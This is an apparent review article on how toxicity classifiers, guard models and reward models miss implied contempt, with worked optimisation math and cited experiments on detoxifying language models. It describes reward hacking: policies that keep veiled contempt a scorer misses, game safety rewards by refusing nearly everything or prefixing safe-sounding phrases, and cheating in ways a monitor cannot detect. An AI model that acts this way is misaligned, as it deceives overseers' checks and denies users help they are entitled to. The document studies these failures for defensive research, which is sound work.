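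### Transfer between explicit and implicit data

A scorer that has learned meaning should recognise hostility even in a form that was rare in its training data. Yin and Zubiaga examined something close to this by training BERT on one dataset and testing it on another. BERT's F1, averaged over the three classes (abusive, offensive and harmless), fell considerably. On Davidson, for example, it was 0.75 after training on Davidson, 0.58 after training on Founta and 0.47 after training on AbuseEval.

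Models detected offensive posts without keywords better when they were trained on datasets with a looser tie between keyword and label and tested on those with a tighter tie than the other way around. This fits the shortcut account, but the share of offensive posts in the training data may also explain it. About 77% of Davidson's posts are labeled "offensive", so a model trained on it may label more posts offensive in general, including some that are implicitly offensive. Davidson contains only 27 offensive posts without a keyword, too few to teach a model much about them directly.

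In *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) tested how well general harmful-speech data prepare a classifier to detect implicit hate. They trained BERT on four general datasets and measured its recall, the share of implicitly hateful posts it flagged, on three datasets with implicit labels, including *Latent Hatred*. They also used a list of about 1,800 offensive terms to estimate how many of the harmful posts in each training dataset were implicit.

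| Training dataset | Harmful posts with no offensive term | Recall on *Latent Hatred* | Recall after removing misleading examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 21% | 70% | 72% |
| Davidson | 14% | 60% | 85% |
| Founta | 36% | 46% | 54% |
| Waseem | 72% | 6% | 64% |

The amount of implicit text does not explain how well the classifiers did, since Waseem had the most and produced by far the worst classifier. The estimate that 72% of it is implicit may be too high, because a word list can miss rare insults, but that could hardly explain a recall of 6%. Unlike Davidson and HateXplain, Waseem concentrates on particular kinds of hate speech, which may have limited what BERT could learn from it. The model also seems to have learned the wrong things from Waseem's labels.

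To look for misleading examples, the team wrote 500 test posts with the help of GPT-4o and two experts. Whenever BERT misjudged a test post, they searched the training posts that carried the label it had wrongly given and found those it represented most similarly to the test post. Annotators had mislabelled some of these training posts, while others were correctly labelled but resembled a test post of the opposite kind. For the Waseem dataset, the team got the best result after removing 8,343 of the 16,907 posts.

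Recall overstates the benefit of this cleaning, because a classifier can raise its recall by flagging more of everything. After cleaning, the Davidson classifier's recall on the implicit hate in *Latent Hatred* rose from 60% to 85%, but its F1 stayed at 0.56. F1 is a slightly unfair measure here, because these tests count explicit hate as a negative, so flagging an open slur lowers the score. But F1 also fell from 0.67 to 0.60 on HateXplain, where every kind of harmful post counts as a positive, so at least part of the gain in recall came from the classifier flagging posts more readily.

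Almohaimeed and colleagues also tried to make the training data more implicit by having Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, rewrite 51,000 harmful posts. When they added all the rewritten posts to the data, or used them in place of the originals, BERT failed to learn from them at any setting they tried. Adding rewritten versions of only the misleading examples did work. The team suggests that a model as small as BERT may not be able to detect such subtle harm. The labels may have been part of the problem, since one of the rewritten posts said only that people from a certain country "need to take more responsibility". A dataset that labels this harmful must also contain many similar sentences labeled safe. Reward models are often twenty or more times the size of BERT and might learn better from subtle examples, but a larger model can't fix contradictory labels.

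Classifiers trained on one implicit hate dataset did not always detect implicit hate in others. BERT trained on *Latent Hatred* found 66% and 71% of the implicit hate in the other two implicit datasets, but BERT trained on either of those two found at most 14% in any other. These datasets also label openly hateful posts as negatives, because their purpose is to separate implicit hate from everything else. Copying their labels directly into a reward dataset would train the reward model to treat slurs as safe.

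### Teaching a classifier what a post implies

A more direct way to teach meaning is to show the classifier what each post implies. Muhamad and Sari (2026), in *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, used statements that annotators had written for *Latent Hatred* and SBIC to spell out what posts imply. During training, their method moves the model's internal representation of a hateful post closer to that of its implied statement and away from that of a similar post with the opposite label. "What a work ethic the Dorvans have" should end up near "Dorvans are lazy" and away from a sincere compliment.

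They compared this with ordinary training on labels, using BERT and HateBERT, a version retrained for abusive language. With HateBERT trained on *Latent Hatred*, the method raised average F1 from 58.8 to 65.0 out of 100 on SBIC and from 54.8 to 60.8 on DynaHate. On held-out posts from *Latent Hatred*, F1 hardly changed (76.5 and 76.4). We would expect this if ordinary training relies on cues that work only within one dataset. A version that used synonym substitutions instead of the implied statements brought no improvement on either new dataset, so the statements seem to have supplied the missing information.

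The other results are less impressive. With SBIC as the training data, the gain over ordinary training was at most about two points. A rival method that groups posts with similar meanings and needs no implied statements did better in several of the tests with BERT.

The trained model still relied on some shortcuts, which Muhamad and Sari found by looking at which posts it placed close together. It placed the sentence "Rats are disgusting" next to a post that called immigrants rats because the two shared a word. It also placed a joke about Donald Trump among posts with a different label because they were about Trump too.

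These experiments don't show whether training on explicit examples helps a scorer detect implicit toxicity more than training on implicit examples helps it detect explicit toxicity. Almohaimeed and colleagues trained classifiers on general hate speech and tested them on implicit hate, but did not run the reverse test. Muhamad and Sari's datasets both mix the two forms, though *Latent Hatred* is mostly implicit. With ordinary training, BERT scored 60.3 on DynaHate after learning from SBIC and 53.3 after learning from *Latent Hatred*, but SBIC is more than twice as large and draws on several sites, so the difference may not come from its mix of explicit and implicit examples. The results do show that a classifier trained on a lot of general hate speech can still be poor at finding implicit hate, and that the reliability and range of the labels matter at least as much as the number of implicit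 posts.

### What recent language models still miss

Developers now use language models far larger than BERT as detectors, and these need only a definition of toxicity and no special training. In *Harm or Humor*, Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026) asked such models which of 2,000 English and 1,000 Arabic jokes were harmful. Seven annotators had labelled the harmful jokes as explicit if their content was openly toxic, or implicit if they took some reasoning or cultural knowledge to decode. In one implicit joke, a man's wife is like treasure because finding her takes a map and a shovel. The table gives recall for four of the models.

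| Model | English, explicit | English, implicit | Arabic, explicit | Arabic, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.4% | 87.9% | 85.6% | 71.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 65.3% | 69.4% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 83.3% | 75.1% | 61.7% | 43.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 30.5% | 56.7% | 41.6% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 missed implicit jokes in Arabic about twice as often as explicit ones. With 274 implicit and 180 explicit jokes, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but its gap in English is small enough to be. This suggests that a strong model can detect implicit jokes almost as well as explicit ones in a language it knows well, but still misses jokes that depend on less familiar dialects and customs. On English memes, where the joke often depends on how the caption relates to the picture, GPT-5.2 found 88.5% of the explicit cases but only 49.7% of the implicit ones.

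Google's Gemini 3 Pro did better on implicit jokes than on explicit ones in English. The annotation rules may partly explain this, because they cover more than contempt for people and count sexual and violent themes as harmful if those themes could cause discomfort. A model can therefore understand a bawdy pun and still be marked wrong for labelling it harmless.

High recall can also be misleading. ALLaM-7B, a model built for Arabic, found 92% of the implicitly toxic Arabic jokes, more than any other model. But its overall accuracy on Arabic jokes was only 56%, so it must also have flagged many harmless ones. A reward model that did the same would penalize ordinary jokes.

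Recent models also miss some of the hostility in ordinary online posts. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to measure hostility in Reddit posts arguing about generative AI. To check the model's labels, they labelled 766 posts by hand and found 112 toxic. GPT-5.4-mini missed 24 of these. Ten of the missed posts used sarcasm or mild derision, and nine expressed contempt for AI-generated content, often by calling it "slop".

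Zhang and colleagues don't report how many sarcastic posts the model caught, so we can't calculate a miss rate from the ten misses. The usual explanation doesn't fit the nine posts about AI content, since many used an openly scornful word. The model may not have classified contempt for a picture as toxicity, and it's reasonable to doubt that it is.

The same model wrongly flagged 32 harmless posts, 13 of which criticised AI products or companies in profane or strong language. So even a recent model told to treat strong criticism as non-toxic by default sometimes reacted to the wording. Another model from OpenAI, GPT-5-mini, missed only about 2% of the toxic posts, but half of the posts it flagged were harmless. Using such a detector to sort reward data could label many harmless replies as toxic.

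### What reward models penalise

None of the models above was used as a reward model. Reward models learn from different data, often preferences between chatbot replies, so they may miss different things. Two studies have examined reward models directly, but both looked at what the models penalize, and neither tested whether they detect implied contempt.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That meant about 128,000 answers for each model built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for each one built on Google's Gemma.

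One of the smaller models gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", and its lowest to slurs, profanity and words for violent crime. A plural noun for Black people scored −9.25, close to "murderers" at −9.50, while "LOVE" scored 4.56. Another model from the same developer gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code, but it also scored "homosexuals" at −11.31, below "jihadists" at −11.06.

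The question explains some of this, since a plural noun for any group of people is an odd answer to it. But it can't explain why a neutral or dated name for a group scores about as badly as a word for killers. Christian and colleagues also compared the ten models' rankings with votes from a website where visitors rank things, people and ideas against each other. The visitors placed "Black people" around 200th among more than 7,000 items, while the reward models placed it around 6,600th on average. The visitors were not a representative sample, but their tastes alone are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

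Another test gives more reason to suspect that the reward model penalizes the word itself. The researchers used an automatic search to find low-scoring replies of two or three tokens, and "Jews" appeared in them both when the question was about the greatest thing ever and when it was about the worst. The word is praise as an answer to the first question and abuse as an answer to the second, so a model that scored replies by their meaning would have given a low score only to the second. However, the other tokens in these replies were nonsense and probably lowered the scores too.

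Christian and colleagues suspect that names for minority groups appear too often in rejected training examples and too seldom in chosen ones. They could not check this because developers publish little about their data. Some of the bias may instead come from the language models the reward models were built on. Reward models with the same base model gave more similar scores, and common words tended to score higher than rare ones even after accounting for how positive the words were. If Christian and colleagues are right about the training data, implicit examples could make reward models penalize these names more, because an implicitly toxic remark often names its target and contains no slur, so the name is the most obvious feature to penalize.

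Single words are very different from the replies that a reward model normally scores. In *HARM*, Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026) used full sentences and a task in which a good answer has to mention something offensive. They had four language models each write three explanations of why a post from SBIC was or was not offensive. For the first explanation, the model was given only the post. For the second, it was also told whether annotators had found the post offensive, and for the third, it was also given their notes on the target group and the stereotype.

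The third explanation is usually the most specific. For the sarcastic compliment about Dorvans, it might be that the writer is mocking them as lazy, while a vaguer explanation would be that the post is unkind. ArmoRM and URM, two general reward models that were among the ten models in the token study, mostly gave higher scores to less informed explanations. ArmoRM scored the third explanation above the second in only 28% of pairs, and URM in 23%.

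People leaned slightly the other way. Vecchi and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rank the explanations of 200 posts by faithfulness. For offensive posts, the crowdworkers ranked the third explanation above the second 59% of the time. A reward model that reproduced these preferences would therefore still choose the second fairly often, but far less than three-quarters of the time. The team's own reward model, trained to prefer the third explanation, chose it in 79% of pairs. Because this is well above the human rate, the model seems to have learned the researchers' ranking rule more than the crowdworkers' judgement.

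The scores also varied with tone. ArmoRM's rewards for the third kind of explanation correlated at 0.45 with an automatic detector's rating of how inoffensive the text was, and at −0.40 with negative sentiment. These correlations can't prove that tone caused the low scores, and explanations based on notes may differ in other ways, such as length or complexity. Still, both studies are consistent with a reward model that reacts to the mention of a sensitive subject without fully processing what the reply says about it. Such a model could give a low score to a reply that points out a veiled insult, yet fail to detect the insult itself.

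### When refusing looks safe

Slurs and group names are cues for harm, but a scorer can also learn cues for safety. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that refusal was one such cue for guard models, which are classifiers that developers run alongside a language model to block harmful prompts and responses. In WildGuardMix, a dataset used to train guards, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, another guard training dataset, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled "harmful".

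Developers can create this association without intending to. They often get their safe responses from models that refuse harmful requests, and their harmful responses from models without safety training, which comply. Very few responses in the resulting data both refuse and cause harm. Refusal wording therefore separates the safe responses from the harmful ones about as well as insults did in the earlier example, and a guard can lower its loss by looking for that wording.

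Feng and colleagues found that guards learn this link, and that refusal wording can lead them to pass a harmful response. Guards trained on the two datasets were the most affected overall. Some released guards from Meta and Alibaba, whose training data are not public, had the same weakness. Smaller guards generally relied on the wording more than larger ones in the same family.

Two guards trained on data from a third source, Aegis2, showed little of the effect. Aegis2's makers had added 5,200 safe responses that did more than refuse, for example by explaining the danger or offering other help. The weaker effect would be expected if the imbalance in the data causes the shortcut, but other differences between the guards could also explain it.

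The experiments tested guard models on harmful content in general and did not test contempt separately. A reward model could learn the same cue, refusal wording, from preference pairs. The needless refusals that NVIDIA used as rejected responses only partly prevent this, because refusal wording still predicts the right answer whenever the prompt is harmful. A reward model that relied on this wording could give a high score to "I can't help with that, though I see why a Dorvan would ask", which opens with a refusal and contains no explicit insult.

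## How optimisation exploits what the reward model misses

A reward model has a blind spot if it gives a remark that implies contempt the same score as a civil reply. The effect on training depends partly on whether the policy already tends to produce such remarks and partly on the exact scores. A short calculation distinguishes a reward that merely fails to discourage these remarks from one that encourages them.

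### The policy that training aims for

For a single prompt, the KL-penalised objective can be written out as a sum over the possible replies:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof of which policy maximises it. Give each reply the weight $w(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, add up the weights of all possible replies to get $Z$, and let $\pi^*(y) = w(y)/Z$. Substituting these into the objective turns it into

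$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So there is exactly one best policy:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

The new probability of each reply is its old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists call this the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

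The formula multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so a reply that model would never write still has zero probability, however well it scores. Two replies with the same score keep the same ratio between their probabilities.

### A worked example

Suppose a user invites a chatbot to join in complaining about Dorvan builders. The starting model responds with explicit abuse 60% of the time, implied contempt 30%, and a clean reply 10%. Let $\beta = 1$.

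Reward A scores explicit abuse −4 and everything else 0. Since $e^{-4}$ is about 0.018, the weight of the explicit replies falls from 0.6 to 0.011, while the other two keep their weights of 0.3 and 0.1. Dividing each weight by the total, 0.411, gives the new shares. Rewards B and C also score explicit abuse −4, but B scores implied contempt −2, while C gives it a bonus of 0.5.

| Replies | Before training | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
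|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 60% | 2.7% | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit | 30% | 73% | 27% | 82% |
| Clean | 10% | 24% | 66% | 17% |
| Toxic in either form | 90% | 76% | 34% | 83% |

After training with Reward A, three in four replies are still toxic, even though the average score rises from −2.4 to about −0.1, close to the maximum of 0. A judge that recognises only explicit abuse would flag under 3% of replies, down from 60% before training.

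The ratio of implicit to clean replies is 3 to 1 before and after optimisation. The two kinds have the same score, so they divide the probability that the explicit replies lost in proportion to what they already had. Reward A fails to remove the implicit replies, but at the optimum it doesn't favour them over clean ones.

The KL penalty makes it harder for training to remove the toxicity that the reward model misses. A policy that gave only clean replies would earn the maximum reward of 0 but incur a penalty of 2.3 for moving so far from the untrained model. Its total of −2.3 would barely improve on the untrained model's −2.4. Optimising Reward A instead selects a policy with a total of −0.9. This policy keeps the implied contempt, because removing it would increase the penalty without raising the reward.

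Reward B cuts toxic replies to about a third, even though it penalises implied contempt only half as much as explicit abuse. It leaves 7% explicit abuse, compared with 2.7% under Reward A. Explicit replies have the same weight under both rewards, but they make up a larger share of the total under Reward B because there is less implicit text. A developer using a judge that detects only explicit abuse would therefore choose the model trained on Reward A, which is more than twice as toxic overall.

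### When the reward favours implied contempt

Under Reward C, implicit replies outnumber clean ones by 5 to 1. Total toxicity still falls from 90% to 83%, because the starting model was so openly abusive that nearly any change would be an improvement. With a weaker KL penalty, this reduction disappears. The table gives the share of toxic replies at the optimum for three values of $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
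|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 34% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 5% | 89% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.1% | 96% |

Under stronger optimisation against Reward A, the toxic share of replies falls no lower than 75%, which was implied contempt's share of the replies that weren't explicit. Stronger optimisation against Reward C makes the model more toxic than it was before training. Reward C's bonus does this under weaker optimisation when the model starts out better behaved. If the starting replies are 10% explicit, 30% implicit and 60% clean, Reward C raises the toxic share from 40% to 45% even at $\beta = 1$.

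This roughly separates the looser definition of reward hacking from the strict one, which requires the true reward to fall. If every toxic reply is equally harmful, the optimum for Reward A can never meet the strict definition, because clean replies always gain some share. The true reward would fall only if implicit text outscored clean text. But implicit toxicity can be more harmful than explicit toxicity. In the worked example, if an implicit reply's harm exceeds an explicit one's by more than about a third, Reward A increases the total harm even though it gives implied contempt no bonus.

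A scorer that reacts to tone could give such a bonus. It might score "What a work ethic the Dorvans have. An example to us all" higher than a civil reply that calls the user's complaint prejudiced, because the first contains only approving words and the second raises an unpleasant subject.

Even a small bonus for implicit replies can have a large effect. Best-of-N sampling uses only the ranking of the replies. With N = 16 and Reward A, implicit and clean replies tie, and about 75% of the winners are implicit. With any bonus at all, an implicit reply wins whenever the 16 include one, and the share rises above 99%. GRPO is similarly insensitive to the size of the bonus, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of 12 implicit and 4 clean replies, the clean ones get an advantage of −1.7 and the implicit ones +0.6, whether the bonus is 0.5 or 0.05.

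Developers who penalise other kinds of misbehaviour face the same risk. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect.

### Traits that spread without being rewarded

The worked example treats implied contempt as a category with its own score. In practice a reward model might have no notion of it, and the trait could still spread. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how this happens with an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. Let $s(y)$ measure how much of a trait a reply has, let $T$ be the policy's average level of the trait, and let $\omega(y)$ be a reply's new probability divided by its old one. If the same reply always has the same amount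 of the trait, then one update changes the average by

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

A trait becomes more common if training tends to raise the probability of replies that have it, whatever the reason. Under Reward A, $\omega$ is about 0.04 for explicit replies and 2.4 for all others, including implicit ones. The share of implicit replies therefore rises by 43 percentage points, although Reward A gives them exactly 0. Soubki and colleagues use the term *hitchhiker* for a trait that spreads without being a target of the reward. They distinguish this from reward hacking because it can happen even when the reward measures the task correctly.

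They tested the equation on a small language model that answered four-option arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint from a supposed user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. When the hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, changing the hint had almost no effect by the end of training. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes.

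Sycophancy itself helped the model in the experiment, because following a hint that is usually right helps a weak model earn reward. Implied contempt can help in a similar way under Reward A. It earns nothing by itself, but a model that uses it in place of an open insult avoids the penalty.

The equation accounts for a change between two versions of a model, but it can't predict where training will end. It also requires a way to measure the trait. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait from the reward. Penalising implied contempt this way would require a reliable detector, and a developer who had one could have used it from the start.

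A few weeks later, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced a second framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Apollo, a safety research organisation, developed it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and wants to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can remove the cause. For toxicity, this would mean finding out whether implied contempt is becoming more common because the reward favours it or because explicit abuse is disappearing. Developers would need to correct the scores in the first case and add a missing penalty in the second.

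The path training takes also matters, because real training rarely reaches the optimum. In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues simulated a simplified GRPO without a KL penalty, in which each possible reply has its own *logit*, a raw number that determines its probability. On average, an update changes a reply's logit in proportion to both the reply's advantage and how often it comes up. Under Reward A, implicit and clean replies have the same advantage, but implicit ones come up three times as often, so their logit initially rises three times as fast. If small updates continue until explicit replies are down to 2.7%, the ratio of implicit to clean replies grows from 3:1 to about 15:1, and clean replies fall to about 6%.

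That figure is not a prediction, because a language model doesn't store a separate number for each reply, and what it learns from one reply affects many others. A KL penalty would also pull the ratio back towards 3 to 1 if training continued long enough. But the calculation shows that a merely blind reward is neutral only at the optimum, and that a run that stops early or has no penalty can favour whichever unpunished habit was already more common. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related point that maximising expected reward itself pushes a policy towards a narrow set of outcomes, and that the KL penalty only opposes that pressure.

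### Refusals, bland text and safe-sounding phrases

A policy can also game a safety score without expressing hostility, by giving answers that are safe but useless. If a user asks how to choose a builder, it can reply "I can't help with that" or write a paragraph about how builders differ and the choice is personal. A reward that measures only safety doesn't favour a helpful answer over either of these, and if refusals score even slightly higher than ordinary answers, training pushes the policy towards refusing.

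Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, saw something like this happen when they trained language models to work alongside a guard model. Their method, Boundary Guidance, rewards a model for replies that the guard can classify with confidence. If $t$ is the guard's estimated probability that a reply is unsafe, the reward is $|t - 0.5|$, usually added to the score of a separate helpfulness reward model.

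When Ball and Haupt dropped the helpfulness score and trained on the guard's signal alone, the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, came to refuse nearly everything. Its harmfulness fell almost to zero, but its helpfulness on harmless requests, as rated by GPT-4.1, fell from 3.14 to 1.24. Three larger models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, became slightly more helpful on such requests. Ball and Haupt suggest that the smallest model lacked the capacity to find a better way to optimise the reward. When the helpfulness score was included, the smallest model's overall helpfulness rose a little.

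The reward in this experiment is unusual because it scores confidently unsafe replies as highly as confidently safe ones. Refusing was one way to earn a high reward, and apparently the easiest for a small model. A usual safety reward favours only safe replies, which should make refusal at least as attractive. The quality of the guard also mattered. When Ball and Haupt trained the 7-billion-parameter model with a weaker guard, ShieldGemma-2B, its helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10.

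Their method has a further weakness, which Ball and Haupt acknowledge. A model might learn to produce more of any harm that the guard confidently misclassifies as safe. Implied contempt could be one such harm, because a sarcastic compliment earns nearly the full reward if the guard rates it safe with high confidence.

Larger models can also game a reward by refusing when the reward clearly favours refusal. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, using a deliberately crude reward that encouraged refusal. A much larger model classified 43% of the answers from a 2-billion-parameter model as reward hacking, and 18% of those from a 32-billion-parameter model. More than half of the larger model's answers were still worse than before this training. On a set that included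 ambiguous questions, the smallest model's rate rose to 48%. Also comparing answers with a reference answer cut the largest model's rate on clear questions to 12%.

In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took away 1 point for anything else. Between 48% and 53% of answers from models trained with GRPO counted as hacking, compared with 67% to 68% for RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. No developer would use this reward on purpose, but a reward model that has learned the refusal-cue shortcut applies a milder version of it.

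Checking for the right words doesn't prevent reward hacking. When Yao and colleagues used keyword matching to give extra points for mentioning what was in the image, hacking rose slightly at every model size, because a model could earn the points by naming objects without using them in its answer. A safety scorer that gives credit for phrases such as "everyone deserves respect" could have the same flaw, since a policy might learn to put the phrase before a remark about Dorvans without changing the remark.

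There is less evidence about bland text. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists overly cautious replies, redundancy and the imitation of good style without substance as known forms of reward hacking, but takes these examples from earlier research on reward models in general. Blandness is also harder to count than refusal, since a vague answer to a hostile prompt may be what a developer wants.

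The usual remedy for needless refusal is to reward helpfulness separately. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) scores replies to harmful prompts with a moderation classifier, and replies to harmless or ambiguous prompts with a general reward model that measures whether the reply completes the task. This removes the incentive to refuse a question about builders. But the moderation classifier never scores the answer, so only the general reward model can penalise an answer that ends with "don't hire a Dorvan".

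## What experiments show about the text models then generate

No published experiment appears to have trained language models on rewards built from different forms of toxicity and then compared what they write. There is therefore no direct test of the worked example's prediction that a language model will keep implying contempt if the reward misses it.

The closest experiments train or steer a model with one set of toxic text, usually explicit, and then score the model's output. The models are small by current standards (0.1 to 7 billion parameters), and in most tests they continue a piece of text instead of answering a user.

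Most of the tests use RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 prompts, each the opening of a sentence from a web page. Researchers usually sample 20 or 25 continuations of each prompt and report two figures. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the score of the most toxic continuation, averaged over all prompts. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Both figures are much higher than the toxicity of a typical continuation. If each continuation had a 1% chance of being toxic, 22% of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation among 25.

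### Rewards built from Jigsaw's comments

*Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (Faal, Schmitt and Yu, 2022) describes an early system called Reinforce-Detoxify. The team trained its reward model on 1.8 million comments that Jigsaw released in 2019, a larger set than the Wikipedia comments from Jigsaw's 2018 competition. They fine-tuned BERT to predict whether a comment was toxic, what kind of toxicity it contained, and which social groups it mentioned. They added group prediction so that the reward model would not treat the groups' names as toxic.

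They then trained the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) using PPO and a KL penalty. On toxic prompts, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.64 to 0.17, and toxicity probability from 70% to 4%. On non-toxic prompts, toxicity probability fell from 23% to 0.5%. They measured toxicity with the Perspective API, which Jigsaw also helped to build, so both the reward and the test could miss any kind of hostility that Jigsaw's raters tended to overlook.

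The way Faal and colleagues prepared the labels may have made the reward depend more on explicit toxicity. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic, and as non-toxic if none did. This left out about 396,000 comments, or 22% of the total, that some raters but fewer than half considered toxic. Raters often disagree about implicit toxicity, so the excluded comments probably included a good deal of it.

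Later researchers kept much the same arrangement. *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (2024) trained its reward classifier on 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments from a Jigsaw competition and used it to train GPT-2 Large. Of the methods it compared, those using reinforcement learning generally produced the least toxic text. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) used 1 minus the Perspective score as its reward and also used Perspective to evaluate the generated text, so a model that had learned to write toxic text Perspective fails to detect would still score very well.

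### The same outputs under two judges

The most useful experiment for comparing explicit and implicit toxicity is in *IF-Guide*, where Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) scored the same outputs with two classifiers. They used Detoxify, an open classifier trained mostly on explicit toxicity, and ToxiGen-RoBERTa, which was fine-tuned to detect implicit toxicity.

The team trained several small models from scratch on a billion tokens of web text and tried five ways of making them less toxic. The table gives expected maximum toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts for one of these models, Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters. The percentages are reductions relative to the untreated model.

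| Method | How it works | Detoxify | ToxiGen-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Ordinary training | 0.585 | 0.548 |
| Word filtering | Replaces training documents that contain a banned word | 0.458 (22%) | 0.450 (18%) |
| Toxicity filtering | Replaces training documents that Detoxify considers toxic | 0.375 (36%) | 0.404 (26%) |
| DPO | Trains on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations | 0.437 (25%) | 0.401 (27%) |
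| RAD | Uses a reward model to steer the choice of each token | 0.162 (72%) | 0.286 (48%) |
| IF-Guide | Finds the training tokens that most promote toxic output and penalises the model for predicting them | 0.118 (80%) | 0.245 (55%) |

Reward-augmented decoding (RAD) is the closest of these methods to training against a reward model, though it doesn't change the language model's weights. At each step, a reward model scores the most likely next tokens, and RAD raises the probability of those that seem likely to lead to non-toxic text.

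The implications of this result for choosing training data depend on what RAD's scorer was trained on. Coalson and colleagues describe the scorer as a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to prefer non-toxic content, but do not name the data. It was very probably Jigsaw's comments. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) trains one alternative scorer on two million of those comments, and another to imitate RAD's released scorer on the same comments. If RAD's scorer did learn from Jigsaw's comments, a reward based mostly on explicit toxicity cut the implicit judge's score by 46% to 51% in all four models that Coalson and colleagues tested this way.

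The signal for IF-Guide also leaned towards explicit toxicity, because the team used Detoxify to pick the toxic continuations that guided the search for harmful training tokens. The DPO pairs came from an earlier study that drew on Wikipedia text, and it is unclear how many of the rejected continuations were explicitly toxic.

These figures appear to be the best available evidence that training against explicit toxicity also reduces implicit toxicity, but a judge tuned to implicit toxicity can also give high scores to explicit words. ToxiGen contains few slurs or swear words, so a classifier trained on it has few examples from which to learn to score them as harmless. Expected maximum toxicity makes this problem worse because it counts only the most toxic of 25 continuations. If one of them is an open insult that both judges score as toxic, the implicit judge's score for that prompt may provide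 no information about the other 24.

The DPO results look like an example of this. In all four models, DPO reduced the two judges' scores by almost the same proportion, for example by 38% and 37% in the smallest model and by 18% and 17% in Llama-3.2-1B. DPO might have reduced explicit and implicit toxicity equally, but it is at least as likely that both judges were mainly scoring the same continuations because so much explicit text remained.

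The result for word filtering is harder to interpret. The filter targets only explicit words, yet it lowered the implicit judge's score by 18%. The judge may have been reacting to those explicit words, or filtering may also have removed implicit toxicity. For example, a web page that calls Dorvans idiots may also hint that they never finish a job, and replacing the page removes both remarks from the training data.

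RAD left little explicitly toxic text in the continuations of non-toxic prompts, so the results for these prompts can be examined more closely. The next table gives the share of these prompts for which each judge flagged at least one of Pythia-1B's 25 continuations. The last column gives the possible range for the share that only ToxiGen-RoBERTa flagged. The lower limit assumes that the two judges' flags overlap as much as possible, and the upper limit assumes that they overlap as little as possible.

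| Method | Detoxify | ToxiGen-RoBERTa | ToxiGen-RoBERTa only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 33.5% | 35.1% | 1.6% to 35.1% |
| DPO | 17.4% | 21.7% | 4.3% to 21.7% |
| RAD | 2.2% | 15.7% | 13.5% to 15.7% |
| IF-Guide | 2.9% | 15.4% | 12.5% to 15.4% |

After RAD, at least 86% of the prompts that the implicit judge flagged had no continuation that Detoxify flagged as toxic. Most of these remaining cases were therefore either implicit toxicity or false alarms. The gap was wider on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, where Detoxify flagged 6% of prompts after RAD and ToxiGen-RoBERTa flagged 33%, so a developer who used only Detoxify would have thought that little toxicity remained.

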